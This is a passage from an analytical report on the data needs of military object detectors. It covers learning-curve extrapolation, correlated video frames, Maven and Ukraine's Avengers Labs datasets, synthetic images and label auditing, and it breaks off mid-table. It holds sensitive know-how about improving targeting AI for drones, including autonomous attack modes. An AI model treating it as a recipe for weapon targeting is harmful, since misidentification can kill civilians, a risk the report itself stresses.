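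In object detection, a power law fitted to a fifth of a set of everyday photographs slightly overestimated how much data the model needed. On a set of driving scenes, one fitted to a tenth of the data could give an estimate as low as 56% of the true requirement. Refitting the curve after each new batch of data raised that worst case to 94% after three rounds and 100% after five.

Mahmood and colleagues therefore recommend planning for up to five rounds of collection and aiming a little above the target score. Where only one round is possible, they suggest fitting several kinds of curve and using the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. For the driving scenes, those bounds contained the true requirement 83 to 91% of the time, but they ranged from a little over half the requirement to about 41 times it.

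Collecting data in rounds also makes sense for an army, but it is harder to do. Mahmood and colleagues assume that every round draws on the same kind of scene. If the enemy puts up nets between the second and third rounds, the earlier measurements no longer fall on the same learning curve as the new ones.

Smaller pilots can instead lead to overestimates of how much data is needed. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) fitted power laws to the results of detectors that had already learned from general photographs, using 1 to 20 examples per class. Across ten detection datasets, the average estimates ranged from 30% too low to more than 1,000 times too high. A model's error falls slowly over the first handful of examples and faster later, so a curve fitted to the early results is too shallow.

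The Amazon team devised a formula whose curve bends, and it predicted scores better than the ordinary power law on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was VisDrone, a set of drone images, where the power law was almost exactly right and the new formula underestimated the data needed by about 30% in a single round. The power law's accuracy there is encouraging for people who work with drone footage, but it was shown on only one drone dataset, of civilian scenes.

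Power laws thus tended to underestimate how much data was needed in the Nvidia tests and overestimate it in the Amazon ones. An assessor can't correct for this by adding a standard safety margin, because the direction of the error depends on the size of the pilot and the dataset.

Some evidence from medicine is more hopeful. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), the slope of the learning curve at about 50 labelled chest X-rays correlated strongly with the level at which performance settled. But hospitals take chest X-rays in a few standard poses, so 50 of them cover much more of the possible variation than 50 pictures of a battlefield would. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview of the methods, reports that extrapolating from pilots varies in accuracy, and that adding similar data from outside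 the pilot gave better results.

More data does not always help. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) examined learning curves for 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves did not have the expected smooth shape. In some, the error rose for a while as the data grew, and in others it rose and never recovered. For a simple neural network, the share was 28%. The datasets were tables of figures, not images, so the percentages may not carry over to object detectors, but they are still a good reason to test a retrained model against the old one before replacing it.

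### Why video overstates volume

In the learning curve, n counts images on the assumption that each is a fresh example. Video badly violates this assumption because a camera recording 25 frames a second produces 500 frames in 20 seconds, and they may all show the same parked vehicle from nearly the same angle.

Survey statisticians deal with a similar problem when they interview many people from one village. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

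effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For video, n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each clip, and r is the correlation between frames from the same clip. When r is 0, frames from the same clip are no more alike than frames from different clips, and when r is 1, a clip adds no more information than a single frame.

A dataset of 100,000 frames from 200 clips of 500 frames each, with r = 0.5, has an effective sample size of 100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.5), or about 400. Each clip is therefore equivalent to about two independent images. Longer clips would hardly change that, because a clip can never be equivalent to more than 1/r independent images.

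This affects how an army should spend its labelling budget. Labelling only 10 frames from each of the 200 clips would give an effective sample size of 364, which is 91% of the information for 2% of the work. Labelling 10 frames from each of 400 clips would give 727.

The formula is exact for estimating an average, such as the share of frames in which branches hide part of the vehicle, provided that the clips are independent and have the same length and the same correlation between frames. For training, it is only a guide. A drone that circles a vehicle records new angles, and a detector may learn more from them than the formula implies. But clips of the same vehicle or the same afternoon are not independent, so the true figure could also be lower. r also depends on what is being estimated or learned. Blur may change from one frame to the next, but the type of vehicle usually stays the same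 throughout a clip. For learning what a type looks like, 200 clips may therefore be worth no more than 200 examples.

Correlated frames can also distort a learning curve. Suppose the pilot's 2,500 images were 25 frames from each of 100 clips. With r = 0.5, their effective sample size is 192. If the engineers double the data by labelling 50 frames from each clip, the effective sample size rises only to 196. The miss rate will barely move, and they may conclude that they have reached the floor. If they double the data by adding 100 new clips instead, the effective sample size doubles to 385. To get a useful curve, engineers should therefore add whole clips at a time, preferably from new places and days.

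### What Maven's image counts mean

Maven's first training sets contained more than 150,000 images, each labelled by a person, and the team hoped to have 1 million by the end of January 2018, according to a December 2017 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Allen, 2017). Divided evenly among Maven's 38 initial object classes, 150,000 images would be about 3,900 per class. Allen wrote that so many were needed because conditions varied, including altitude, image resolution, viewing angle and how densely the objects were packed.

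The larger figure that people often quote, at least 4 million labelled images of military objects such as warships, comes from Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, and its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives a vaguer figure, "millions of data labels". Labels are a different unit from images, because one satellite image can contain hundreds of labelled vehicles. The public satellite dataset xView, for example, has about 1 million labelled objects in 60 classes, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. Neither the Maven figures nor Ukraine's figure of five million frames shows how many images were neighbouring frames of the same video.

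The Economist's account of Manson's book says that training one algorithm "might take" 10,000 images. If each of the more than 1,500 algorithms Maven had in 2021 and 2022 had needed its own 10,000, the total would have been over 15 million images, so the estimate cannot describe a separate collection for every algorithm. Many of them probably shared images, were versions of one another, or trained on fewer. The figure is best read as a rough size for one narrow task in one kind of setting.

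Going from 150,000 images to 4 million is a 27-fold increase, which would cut the error by about two-thirds on a curve with b = 0.322 and no floor. But Maven also moved from drone video of a few theatres to satellite images, ships and new parts of the world. Much of the extra data must therefore have gone into widening what the models could do, and the number of images for any one object in any one setting may have grown far less.

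The agency evidently expects to need much more. Breaking Defense reported that the agency had awarded the company Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over at most seven years. Officials described it as the US government's largest AI labelling project to date, and Maven is one of its main users.

### Starting from a pretrained model

To build a detector, most teams start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general image collection to pick out features such as edges, wheels and shadows. They then adapt it with a smaller set of military images. This saves a lot of labelling, but the effects of any tampering with the pretrained model can carry over to the new one.

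*Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) measured the benefit for images from synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The researchers pretrained a model on different numbers of unlabelled radar images, then adapted it to four tasks using labelled data. Higher scores are better.

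| Radar images used for pretraining | EuroSAT | BigEarthNet | DFC2020 | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 50.2 | 78.0 |
| 2,439 | 85.1 | 73.7 | 52.6 | 79.5 |
| 12,198 | 87.6 | 76.1 | 54.6 | 79.9 |

Pretraining on 12,198 images raised the scores by 2 to 4 points. The result was statistically indistinguishable from pretraining on all 243,968 images on BigEarthNet, but the gap was still significant on the other three tasks. The tasks involve mapping land cover and floods, with pixels about ten metres across, so the gains are weak evidence that pretraining would help a model find a lorry.

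For recognising vehicles, the content of the pretraining images can matter more than how closely they resemble the final task. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) compared a model pretrained on about 1.7 billion images from the web with a related one pretrained on about 500 million satellite images. The satellite model did no better on radar images of military targets. The researchers believe that models learn about whole scenes from satellite images and about objects from web images.

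They also found that adding 68,000 radar images of vehicles to the pretraining data of their own model improved its results on a separate vehicle dataset by 15%. The added images cover 40 classes of vehicle, according to the survey of public radar datasets in *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026). Few collections are that large. The separate test dataset has only 5,380 images of 10 targets, and another, for detecting vehicles against complex backgrounds, has 1,044. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) calls methods that need few labels the key to overcoming this shortage, and suggests transferring knowledge from ordinary photographs, which are cheaper to label.

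Some methods need very few examples, at least on easy data. In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), a model trained on 20 radar images per class identified more than 96% of targets in MSTAR, a 1990s US dataset of ten target types. With over 70 images per class, it passed 99%. In a harder experiment, 10 images per class gave 63.5% accuracy, and the model needed 150 per class to reach 90.7%. In another, going from 10 images per class to 40 raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 70.7%, so the minimum amount of data needed there appears to be high.

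MSTAR makes these methods look better than they are because each image is a small cut-out with one target in the middle. The model only has to classify the target, whereas a detector searching a landscape has to find it first and ignore everything else.

A bigger pretrained model is not always better for a small dataset. *SARMAE* (2025), which also tests its pretrained radar model with 40 images per class, compares two sizes of the model. The larger version tended to overfit on MSTAR and on a small set of ship images, but it consistently beat the smaller one on large benchmarks.

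For infrared drone images, the best comparison is the TNO experiment, in which about a thousand images from a low-flying drone helped to double a detector's score on such images. The detector had plenty of other infrared images to learn from, so it needed relatively few new ones to cope with a new height. The most realistic saving for an army is probably to collect hundreds or thousands of images for each important new condition instead of tens of thousands. None of these experiments suggests that a pretrained model can do without any images of the new condition.

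### Rare classes

An overall miss rate can hide a very poor result on a rare vehicle, which could be the air defence launcher that the army most needs to find. In the coverage table's example, the most common type supplied 3,000 of the 10,000 images and the rarest supplied 100. If both follow the same learning curve, with b = 0.322 and no floor, a model that misses 10% of the common type will miss about 30% of the rare one. If the model missed every vehicle of the rare type, overall recall would fall by only another 0.7 points, assuming that the test set had the same mix.

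On that curve, the army needs 3,000 images of the rare type to cut its miss rate to 10%. Random collection would take 300,000 images in all, since only one in a hundred shows the launcher, while seeking out the launcher would take 2,900 more. The real gap between the classes may be smaller, because a model can apply much of what it learns about one armoured vehicle to another. Mahmood and colleagues ran their estimates for a single class as well as for whole datasets and saw the same trends, so engineers can draw a separate curve for each class that matters.

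Class imbalance also affects training directly. The training algorithm reduces the total penalty over all the examples, and a class with 1% of the examples contributes little to that total. Engineers can compensate by showing the model images of the rare class more often, or by increasing the penalty for getting them wrong. Both methods can help, but neither adds information, and a model shown the same hundred images 30 times each may memorise them.

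Rebalancing can also make confidence scores misleading. Suppose engineers train a model to separate launchers from lorries on equal numbers of each, but in the field only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. In the balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. In the field, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know how common launchers are, but in war they often have to guess.

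Some types will be missing from the data completely, and reweighting cannot help with those. Nagy proposes that contracts require developers to deliver tables of missing and sparse classes. A buyer would then at least know about the gaps before using the model.

### Civilian objects that look like targets

Minibuses, tractors and farm lorries are usually plentiful and easy to film, but they can outnumber military vehicles so heavily that even a low error rate produces many false detections.

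If a district has 20 military lorries and 2,000 civilian ones, a detector that finds 16 of the military lorries and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military will make 40 false detections. Its precision is then 16 out of 56, or 29%. To reach 90% precision with the same 16 correct detections, it could make at most one false detection, an error rate of 0.05%. On a curve with b = 0.322 and no floor, that 40-fold reduction in error would take about 95,000 times as many images.

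No army can collect that many, so engineers choose the images more carefully. They run the detector over civilian areas, gather its false detections, have people label them correctly and add them to the training set. One picture of a canvas-covered farm lorry that was wrongly flagged improves the detector more than a thousand pictures of hatchbacks it would never flag. An army can do much of this in peacetime without seeing any enemy vehicles, as long as it films the kinds of lorry people drive where it expects to fight.

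Some images lack the detail needed to identify an object. In a satellite picture with pixels 30 centimetres across, like those in xView, a lorry six metres long and two and a half metres wide covers about 20 pixels by 8. If a farm lorry and an army lorry look the same at that size, more training data will not stop the algorithm from confusing them, and the army needs a sharper sensor or a closer look before anyone decides to strike.

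## Obtaining data from war, exercises and simulation

Once an army knows which cells of its coverage table are empty, it has to find images to fill them. It has seven main sources, and each leaves gaps.

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own combat footage | The current enemy, with real camouflage, damage and weather | Places where the army has not fought, and vehicles nobody noticed | The army, if its units keep the recordings |
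| Peacetime surveillance | Foreign bases, ships and vehicles in normal use | Wartime camouflage and damage, and viewpoints nobody needed before | The service or agency that owns the sensor |
| Exercises | Chosen vehicles in known positions, filmed from any angle | Most enemy equipment, and how a real enemy hides it | The armies taking part |
| Captured equipment | The real enemy vehicle, close up and from every side | Later versions, and how crews use it in the field | Whoever captured it |
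| Allies' data | An enemy that the ally watches or fights | Whatever the ally withholds | The ally |
| Commercial and public images | Many countries, and plenty of civilian objects | Often the date, place and camera, and scenes nobody thought worth posting | Companies, website users and their governments |
| Synthetic data | Any combination of conditions that engineers can model | Details they did not know about or did not think to include | Whoever owns the software and the 3D models |

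Armed forces can use their own recordings as training data only if they save them. When the Maven team tried to build a model for hunting submarines, it found that the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives at the end of each mission. The navy put up some resistance before such data became available, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Wiping a drive may be a sensible precaution on an aircraft that carries secrets, but if 20 aircraft each flew 100 eight-hour missions a year, it would destroy 16,000 hours of recordings annually. An assessor should therefore ask the crews, as well as headquarters, what happens to recordings after landing.

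A big advantage of exercises over war is that the organisers can log where every vehicle was and check the labels against the log, even for vehicles that no annotator could see. In an account of an allied drone-swarm exercise quoted by The Canary (2026), the British Army said that AI needs to see thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects and tell friendly forces from enemy ones. An exercise is a poor place to train a model to tell the sides apart if friendly vehicles play the enemy. If the crews playing the enemy mark their vehicles with orange panels, for example, the model may learn to look for the panels.

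Captured vehicles can provide training data on enemy equipment. In June 2026 Ukraine launched Trophylab, which shares information about captured Russian weapons (Nordmo, 2026, *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi*). Engineers who can measure a captured launcher can build an accurate 3D model of it and photograph it from angles missing from drone footage. But even 5,000 photographs of one launcher show very little of how such launchers vary.

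### Ukraine's Avengers Labs

Few armies have recent footage of a large war, so several have turned to Ukraine for it. On 12 March 2026, the Ukrainian government announced that it would let allies train drone software on its battlefield data, which foreign governments and companies had been seeking (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) puts the footage at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added each day.

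The best-documented part of this effort is Avengers Labs, a platform on which companies and partner countries train their own models. It was built by the team behind DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a growing dataset of 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. The sensors that supply the data include thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

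Two million hours of video at 25 frames a second would contain 180 billion frames, so 5 million labelled frames are about one in 36,000. Most neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so labelling such a small share is less of a problem than the ratio suggests. According to UNITED24 Media, the labelled frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied an average of about 100 frames, and the number of flights would be a better guide to the dataset's variety than the number of frames.

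Britain was the first foreign country to get access to Avengers Labs. President Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a declaration in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, and on 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the ministry particularly wanted technology that would keep working with poor communications or without satellite navigation. By then more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, and three products tested on it were in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*.

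Denmark followed in November, when its Defence AI Centre signed an access agreement with the Ukrainian ministry, alongside a broader letter of intent between the two defence ministers. The Danes will be able to train, adjust and evaluate models on the platform and use the results in their own systems, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The two countries also plan to develop models that both forces can use. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) pointed out that the Danish ministry did not specify what military tasks the models would perform or when they would be ready.

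Germany made a separate agreement in April 2026 covering data from DELTA and other Ukrainian systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). This helps explain why several agreements that year were announced as a "first". Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but Britain was the first to use the platform itself.

### What a partner can and cannot see

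Companies must pass a background check before joining. Their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the companies must not own businesses there, be under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. A Cabinet resolution from March 2026 sets out the full rules.

Partners then bring their models into a secure environment and cannot download or transfer the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting. These restrictions also offer some protection against theft and tampering. Ritters describes the scheme as giving allies "direct access" to the footage, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that partners at Avengers Labs have no direct access to the dataset.

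These terms make an assessor's job much harder, though they are reasonable for a country at war. An assessor who can't open the images can't fill in a coverage table, look for near-duplicates, or check whether annotators labelled burnt-out tanks the same way as intact ones. If anonymisation removes the place and time of a recording, even the Ukrainian staff who prepare the data for partners may be unable to count the snowy scenes or keep all the frames from one flight together in either the training or the test set.

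The delay can make the footage out of date, because Russian crews keep changing how their vehicles look. With a three-month delay, partners would have received footage of the striped trucks of mid-2026 in the autumn, when the crews might already have been using another pattern. This could matter a great deal for a drone flying over Donetsk the following week, though it would hardly affect a Danish model meant for a future war.

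A partner can make up for some of this by asking Ukraine for information that reveals no individual image: the number of flights the frames came from, counts by target type, season and sensor, the labelling guide, and the rule for separating training from test data. It can also test the finished model at home on its own images, since a good score inside the platform would show only that the model works on Ukrainian data.

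Partners also depend on Ukraine's continued goodwill. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* respects each country's sovereignty over its own data and creates no legal obligations. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, describe Kyiv as turning its data into strategic leverage. A country that lost access could keep using a model it had already taken home, but could not retrain it on the platform's data. Models for a changing battlefield soon need retraining.

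The first British pilot project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for protecting military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". Data from a war is an odd match for this task. However useful the Ukrainian data is, the company will also need a good deal of British data, because a sensor along a fence in England will pick up ordinary activity such as dog walkers and delivery vans.

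### What the 70% figure leaves out

The Ukrainian ministry says that a detection system trained on the Avengers dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, and helps to identify targets by day and by night. Janes dates that release to 10 August 2026.

The figure measures recall, and the ministry gives no precision or false detection rate. A model could reach 70% recall by putting boxes on almost everything. At one false detection per stream, 100,000 streams would produce 100,000 false boxes a month, or about 3,300 a day. An older release from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, gives a count of detected vehicles and equipment, but also omits precision and the false detection rate. It does not specify whether a tank filmed by two drones counts once or twice.

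The harm false detections can do depends on how the model is used. The ministry names two common uses for models trained on the dataset. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, so a person has at least looked at the target. In the other, a drone enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes attacking, the drone could mistake a minivan for a target and kill the people inside.

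In most tests, people count the targets by watching the video and marking what they see. Suppose the video contains 1,000 targets and the annotators find 800. If the model detects 560 of those and none of the others, it scores 70%, though it has found only 56% of all the targets. The targets that people overlook tend to be well hidden, and a model trained on people's labels will probably overlook many of them too.

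The definition of a detection can also change the score. A tester could score each frame separately, or count a vehicle as found if the model detects it at least once while it is in view. If a model detects a vehicle in 10% of frames, and frames are independent, it has a 72% chance of detecting it at least once in 12 frames. Real frames are not independent, so the model would need more of them to reach that chance, but its recall could still be 10% under the first rule and 70% under the second.

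The average may also cover very different kinds of target. If four-fifths of the targets are vehicles and the rest are infantry, a model that finds 80% of the vehicles needs to find only 30% of the infantry to reach 70% overall. On a front where half the targets were infantry, the same model would find 55% of all targets.

The ministry has not published how it ran the test, including whether the test flights were separate from the training flights. It also has not explained how the system tells enemy vehicles from Ukrainian ones, when both armies drive tanks of the same Soviet designs. DELTA may help, because it records where forces are, but in that case some of the 70% is due to DELTA and would not carry over to a Danish model without it. The figure may still be right, and the system may be very useful to a tired analyst watching many screens. But an army could not use the figure to decide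 whether a model is safe to put in a weapon.

### Other data programmes and the private market

Brave1 Dataroom, which is separate from Avengers Labs, is used by more than 100 Ukrainian companies to train models, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Its data is intended especially for stopping Shahed-type drones, UNITED24 Media reports. That makes it useful for air defence, but a large collection of images of drones against the sky would do little to help a model find vehicles under trees.

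CSIS found that Ukrainian companies use footage from their own battlefield operations and from social media in addition to government data. A company that films with its own drones gets images from the same camera its model will use, which a shared platform can't guarantee. However, those images come only from the units that buy its drones.

Russia says it also supplies combat footage for training military AI. On 12 October 2026 the state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), reported a defence ministry announcement of a service that gives drone developers processed combat footage. The footage comes from small strike drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, and from other multirotor and fixed-wing drones. More than 40 organisations have reportedly joined. The ministry did not give the number of images or any results, so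 the scale and usefulness of the service are hard to judge. Russia probably does have such a programme, since its drones have also filmed the war. Their footage presumably includes Western vehicles given to Ukraine, so it could help train algorithms to target the same vehicles in other armies.

Armies can also buy footage. Enabled Intelligence, the American company with the large Maven labelling contract, plans to train AI models on 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). According to UNITED24 Media, the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the data supports intelligence gathering, offensive and defensive operations, and getting supplies into dangerous areas. MIT Technology Review reported on a wider private market in drone data in September 2026.

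Half a million hours is 57 years of video, but that total doesn't show how many labelled examples the footage contains. Taking one frame a minute would yield 30 million images. Labelling them at 30 seconds each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 people. A buyer should therefore ask how much of a collection is labelled and who labelled it.

The buyer should also ask where the footage came from. Enabled Intelligence does not disclose exactly who supplied it, according to RBC-Ukraine. The company may have good reasons, such as protecting the units that filmed it, but the buyer cannot fully trace the footage. This also makes testing harder, because footage of the same flight could reach an army through two sellers, or through a seller and an ally. If engineers train a model on one source's footage and test it on the other's, believing them to be independent, some of the test images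 may be copies of training images, and the score will be too high.

### Cameras record what crews were looking for

Even an honest and complete archive gives a distorted picture of the battlefield, because somebody chose where to point each camera and which recordings to keep. Statisticians call this a selection effect. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the real shares of each type of vehicle, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances that a vehicle of each type ends up in the archive, then

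share of type k in the archive = p_k s_k / (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_K s_K).

Suppose that 10% of the enemy's vehicles are tanks and 90% are lorries, and that crews keep footage of 60% of the tanks they could have filmed but only 10% of the lorries. Tanks then make up 40% of the archive (0.06 out of 0.15). Ukrainian crews have a particular reason to save footage of their strikes, because they earn points for verified ones (Lehrer, 2026, *What Ukraine’s Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access*).

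Engineers who know the values of s can correct the proportions by giving each image a weight of 1/s, so that here each lorry counts six times as much as each tank. In practice they have to estimate s, perhaps by comparing the archive with a few flights that followed a fixed route and kept everything. The correction also assumes that the lorries in the archive resemble those missing from it. It fails where s is zero, because if no crew ever noticed an infantry fighting vehicle parked under trees, the archive has no such image to weight.

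The crew's purpose also affects how a target looks in the video. The pilot of a strike drone usually knows roughly where the target is and flies straight at it, so the target tends to sit near the middle of the picture and grow. A surveillance drone records mostly empty ground, with perhaps a few pixels of vehicle near the edge. Combat video also shows people and vehicles reacting to an attack, such as a soldier jumping aside or a driver swerving. Such video is useful for a drone in its final approach, but it shows little of how the same people look when they don't know anyone is watching.

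Recordings of an operator's screen can also mislead a model if they include the crosshairs. Because operators put crosshairs on targets, the model can learn to find the crosshairs instead of the targets. It would then do well in a test on similar recordings but badly on a live camera feed without crosshairs. Engineers should use the original video from the camera or, if they can't get it, check how the model performs when they cover or move the crosshairs.

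Ukraine has no jungle, desert or tropical sea, so the Ukrainian footage can't cover all conditions, despite the claim by Kant, who is selling it, that "you get every weather condition, every terrain type". How well it suits another army depends on the war that army expects. A Danish force facing Russian vehicles on the Baltic coast would meet much of the same equipment in a fairly similar climate. The footage would include few of the ships and none of the coast relevant to a war over Taiwan, and Maven's experience in the Philippines suggests how badly a model can perform in a setting it wasn't trained on. Even in the Baltic, the civilian vans, farm machinery and roadside buildings would be different, and a model has to learn not to target them.

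### When synthetic images help

If nobody has filmed the scene they need, engineers can create it. They may build a 3D model of a vehicle and render it in a simulated landscape, use a generative model to add snow or netting to a real photograph, or convert an image from one kind of sensor so that it looks as if it came from another. Simulation is especially attractive for rare vehicles because the computer has placed the object and can draw an exact box around it, even when branches hide most of it. The agreement between Britain and Ukraine also includes research on synthetic data.

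Recent measurements suggest that synthetic images can fill part of a gap in training data. Training with generated camouflage recovered less than half of the performance that TNO's detector had lost on camouflaged vehicles. Fang and colleagues' gains from generated images varied so widely that an army can't assume a gain measured in one town will hold in the next.

TNO's infrared experiment gives a rough idea of how much substitute data helps compared with real data. On images from low-flying drones, colour pictures converted to grey improved the detector less than a third as much as real infrared images did. Grey conversion is a crude substitute, so a better one might close more of the gap. The result is consistent with Kant's argument that simulation cannot replicate real footage, though he has an interest in making that argument. Substitutes are still useful where no real images are available.

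To measure what synthetic images contribute to a particular project, engineers should train the same model on real images only, on synthetic images only, and on both, then test all three versions on real images that none of them has seen. The camouflage result compares real images with a mixture, so it does not show how well a model trained only on synthetic images would perform. That matters when nobody has photographed an enemy vehicle and synthetic images may be the only ones available. A fourth version, trained on as many extra real images as the simulation budget could have bought, would show whether the money would have been better spent on real images. All versions need to be tested on real images because a model may have learned features that appear only in the simulator's images.

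### How simulated images teach false cues

A model learns whatever lowers its penalty for errors, and the difference between real and simulated images can be easy to learn. Suppose engineers want a model to detect missile launchers in images. Only 50 of their 1,000 real images show a launcher, so they add 2,000 simulated images that all show one. Launchers now appear in 2,050 of the 3,000 images.

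A model that used only this overall share would give every image a score of 0.68. Its average penalty, using the negative logarithm from the first section, would be 0.62. Suppose instead that the model learns only to recognise the unnaturally clean look of the simulated images. It can then give those images a score of 1 and the real ones a score of 0.05, which cuts the average penalty to 0.07. The training run appears to have gone very well, but the model has learned nothing about launchers. In the field, where every image is real, it would give them all a score of 0.05.

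The model would probably still learn something about launchers, but the shortcut makes doing so less necessary. The engineers can remove the shortcut by simulating empty scenes too, so that launchers appear in the same share of simulated and real images. If that share is 5%, whether an image looks simulated doesn't help predict whether it contains a launcher. But only 100 of the 2,000 simulated images would then contain launchers, so the engineers may prefer to show the model real launchers more often and aim for launchers in half the images in each group.

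Subtler cues can remain even when the numbers are balanced. A pasted vehicle may have sharper edges than its surroundings, or a shadow that falls the wrong way. In simulated thermal images, every engine may be hot, although a real tank that has stood in a wood all night can be as cold as the trees. A simulator may also place vehicles only in the middle of open ground because nobody programmed it to place them elsewhere. Engineers can look for such cues by removing the vehicle from a simulated scene while leaving its shadow and the disturbed pixels around it. If the model still detects a tank, it was relying on the shadow or those pixels.

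Generative models can introduce a different error by altering the vehicle when they edit the scene. If a model that is asked to add netting also shortens a gun barrel or redraws a turret, a self-propelled howitzer may end up looking like a tank but keep the label "howitzer". A few hundred such images could do more harm than good to a detector whose main difficulty is telling the two apart. Someone who knows the vehicles therefore has to check the generated images, which reduces the labour saved by using synthetic data.

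## Checking that the labels are true

Unlike simulated scenes, real footage needs people to draw the boxes and choose the classes, and some of their labels will be wrong. An assessor needs to know how many labels are wrong and what kinds of error they contain, because some kinds harm a detector's performance much more than others.

### From written definitions to a sampled audit

Labelling starts with a written guide that specifies whether an infantry fighting vehicle or a burnt-out hull counts as a tank, how small an object can be before annotators skip it, and whether the box around a half-hidden vehicle covers only the visible part. Without shared rules, annotators make different choices. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that some public datasets of drones have boxes drawn tightly around the body, while others include the arms and blurred propellers. If the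 body fills 20 by 20 pixels and the whole drone 30 by 30, the two boxes overlap by only 44%. A detector that reproduced one convention perfectly would fail every test under the other, because tests usually require an overlap of at least 50%.

Annotators practise on images whose labels experts have already agreed on, and start real work once they reach a set score. Managers can later slip more of these images into the daily work to see whether accuracy drops as people get tired.

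Next, two people label the same images without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose nine vehicles in ten are lorries, and two annotators agree on 91% of the vehicles. If each of them had written "lorry" at random nine times in ten, they would still have agreed on 82%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

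Here it is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, so the annotators achieved half of the possible improvement over guessing.

A senior annotator usually settles the disagreements. If most of them involve the same two classes, the guide is probably at fault, and rewriting it and relabelling those classes is better than settling each case separately. The original answers are also worth keeping, because they show which vehicles are hard to identify. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, kept them when relabelling four public datasets. Annotators first marked every object that might belong to a class, then repeated the search to add objects they had missed. Two annotators worked on each box, and at least 11 chose the class. Combining the class choices gives a "soft label", such as 70% tank and 30% howitzer.

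Finally, experts review the rare and disputed classes, and someone outside the labelling team audits a random sample to estimate the error rate of the whole set. In the relabelling project, experts searched 500 or 600 images from each dataset for unlabelled objects. They found that 11% to 42% of objects had been missing from the original labels, and 4% to 12% were still missing from the new ones. Only one expert looked at each image, so the true figures could be higher.

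### Why agreement does not prove a label true

Suppose two annotators are sorting lorries into military and civilian, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree on 82% of the lorries, and only 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong.

Suppose that 8% of the vehicles are farm lorries with canvas covers, and that a vague guide leads both annotators to label them all as military. Agreement rises slightly, to 83%, but 10.7% of the agreed labels are now wrong. Hiring nine more annotators would not help, because all eleven would follow the same guide. A good decoy causes the same problem, since it may look like a tank to everyone when seen from above.

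Experts also make mistakes. Air Force Times reports that human analysts identify objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for Maven. People labelling without time pressure may do better, but an auditor who was right 84% of the time would wrongly reject about 160 of 1,000 correct labels.

### How often each kind of error occurs

Someone labelling an infantry fighting vehicle under trees could call it a lorry, fail to notice it, or draw the box partly over a shadow. A correct label can also go out of date, for example if a record still lists a barracks that the enemy left two years ago.

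Penquitt and colleagues counted the first three kinds of error by comparing the original labels with their own new ones. Each cell in the table gives two figures, the first for all objects and the second for only those at least 40 pixels tall whose new labels had at least 80% confidence. Both are percentages of the number of original labels.

| Dataset | Missing | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
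|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 8.4 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 2.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
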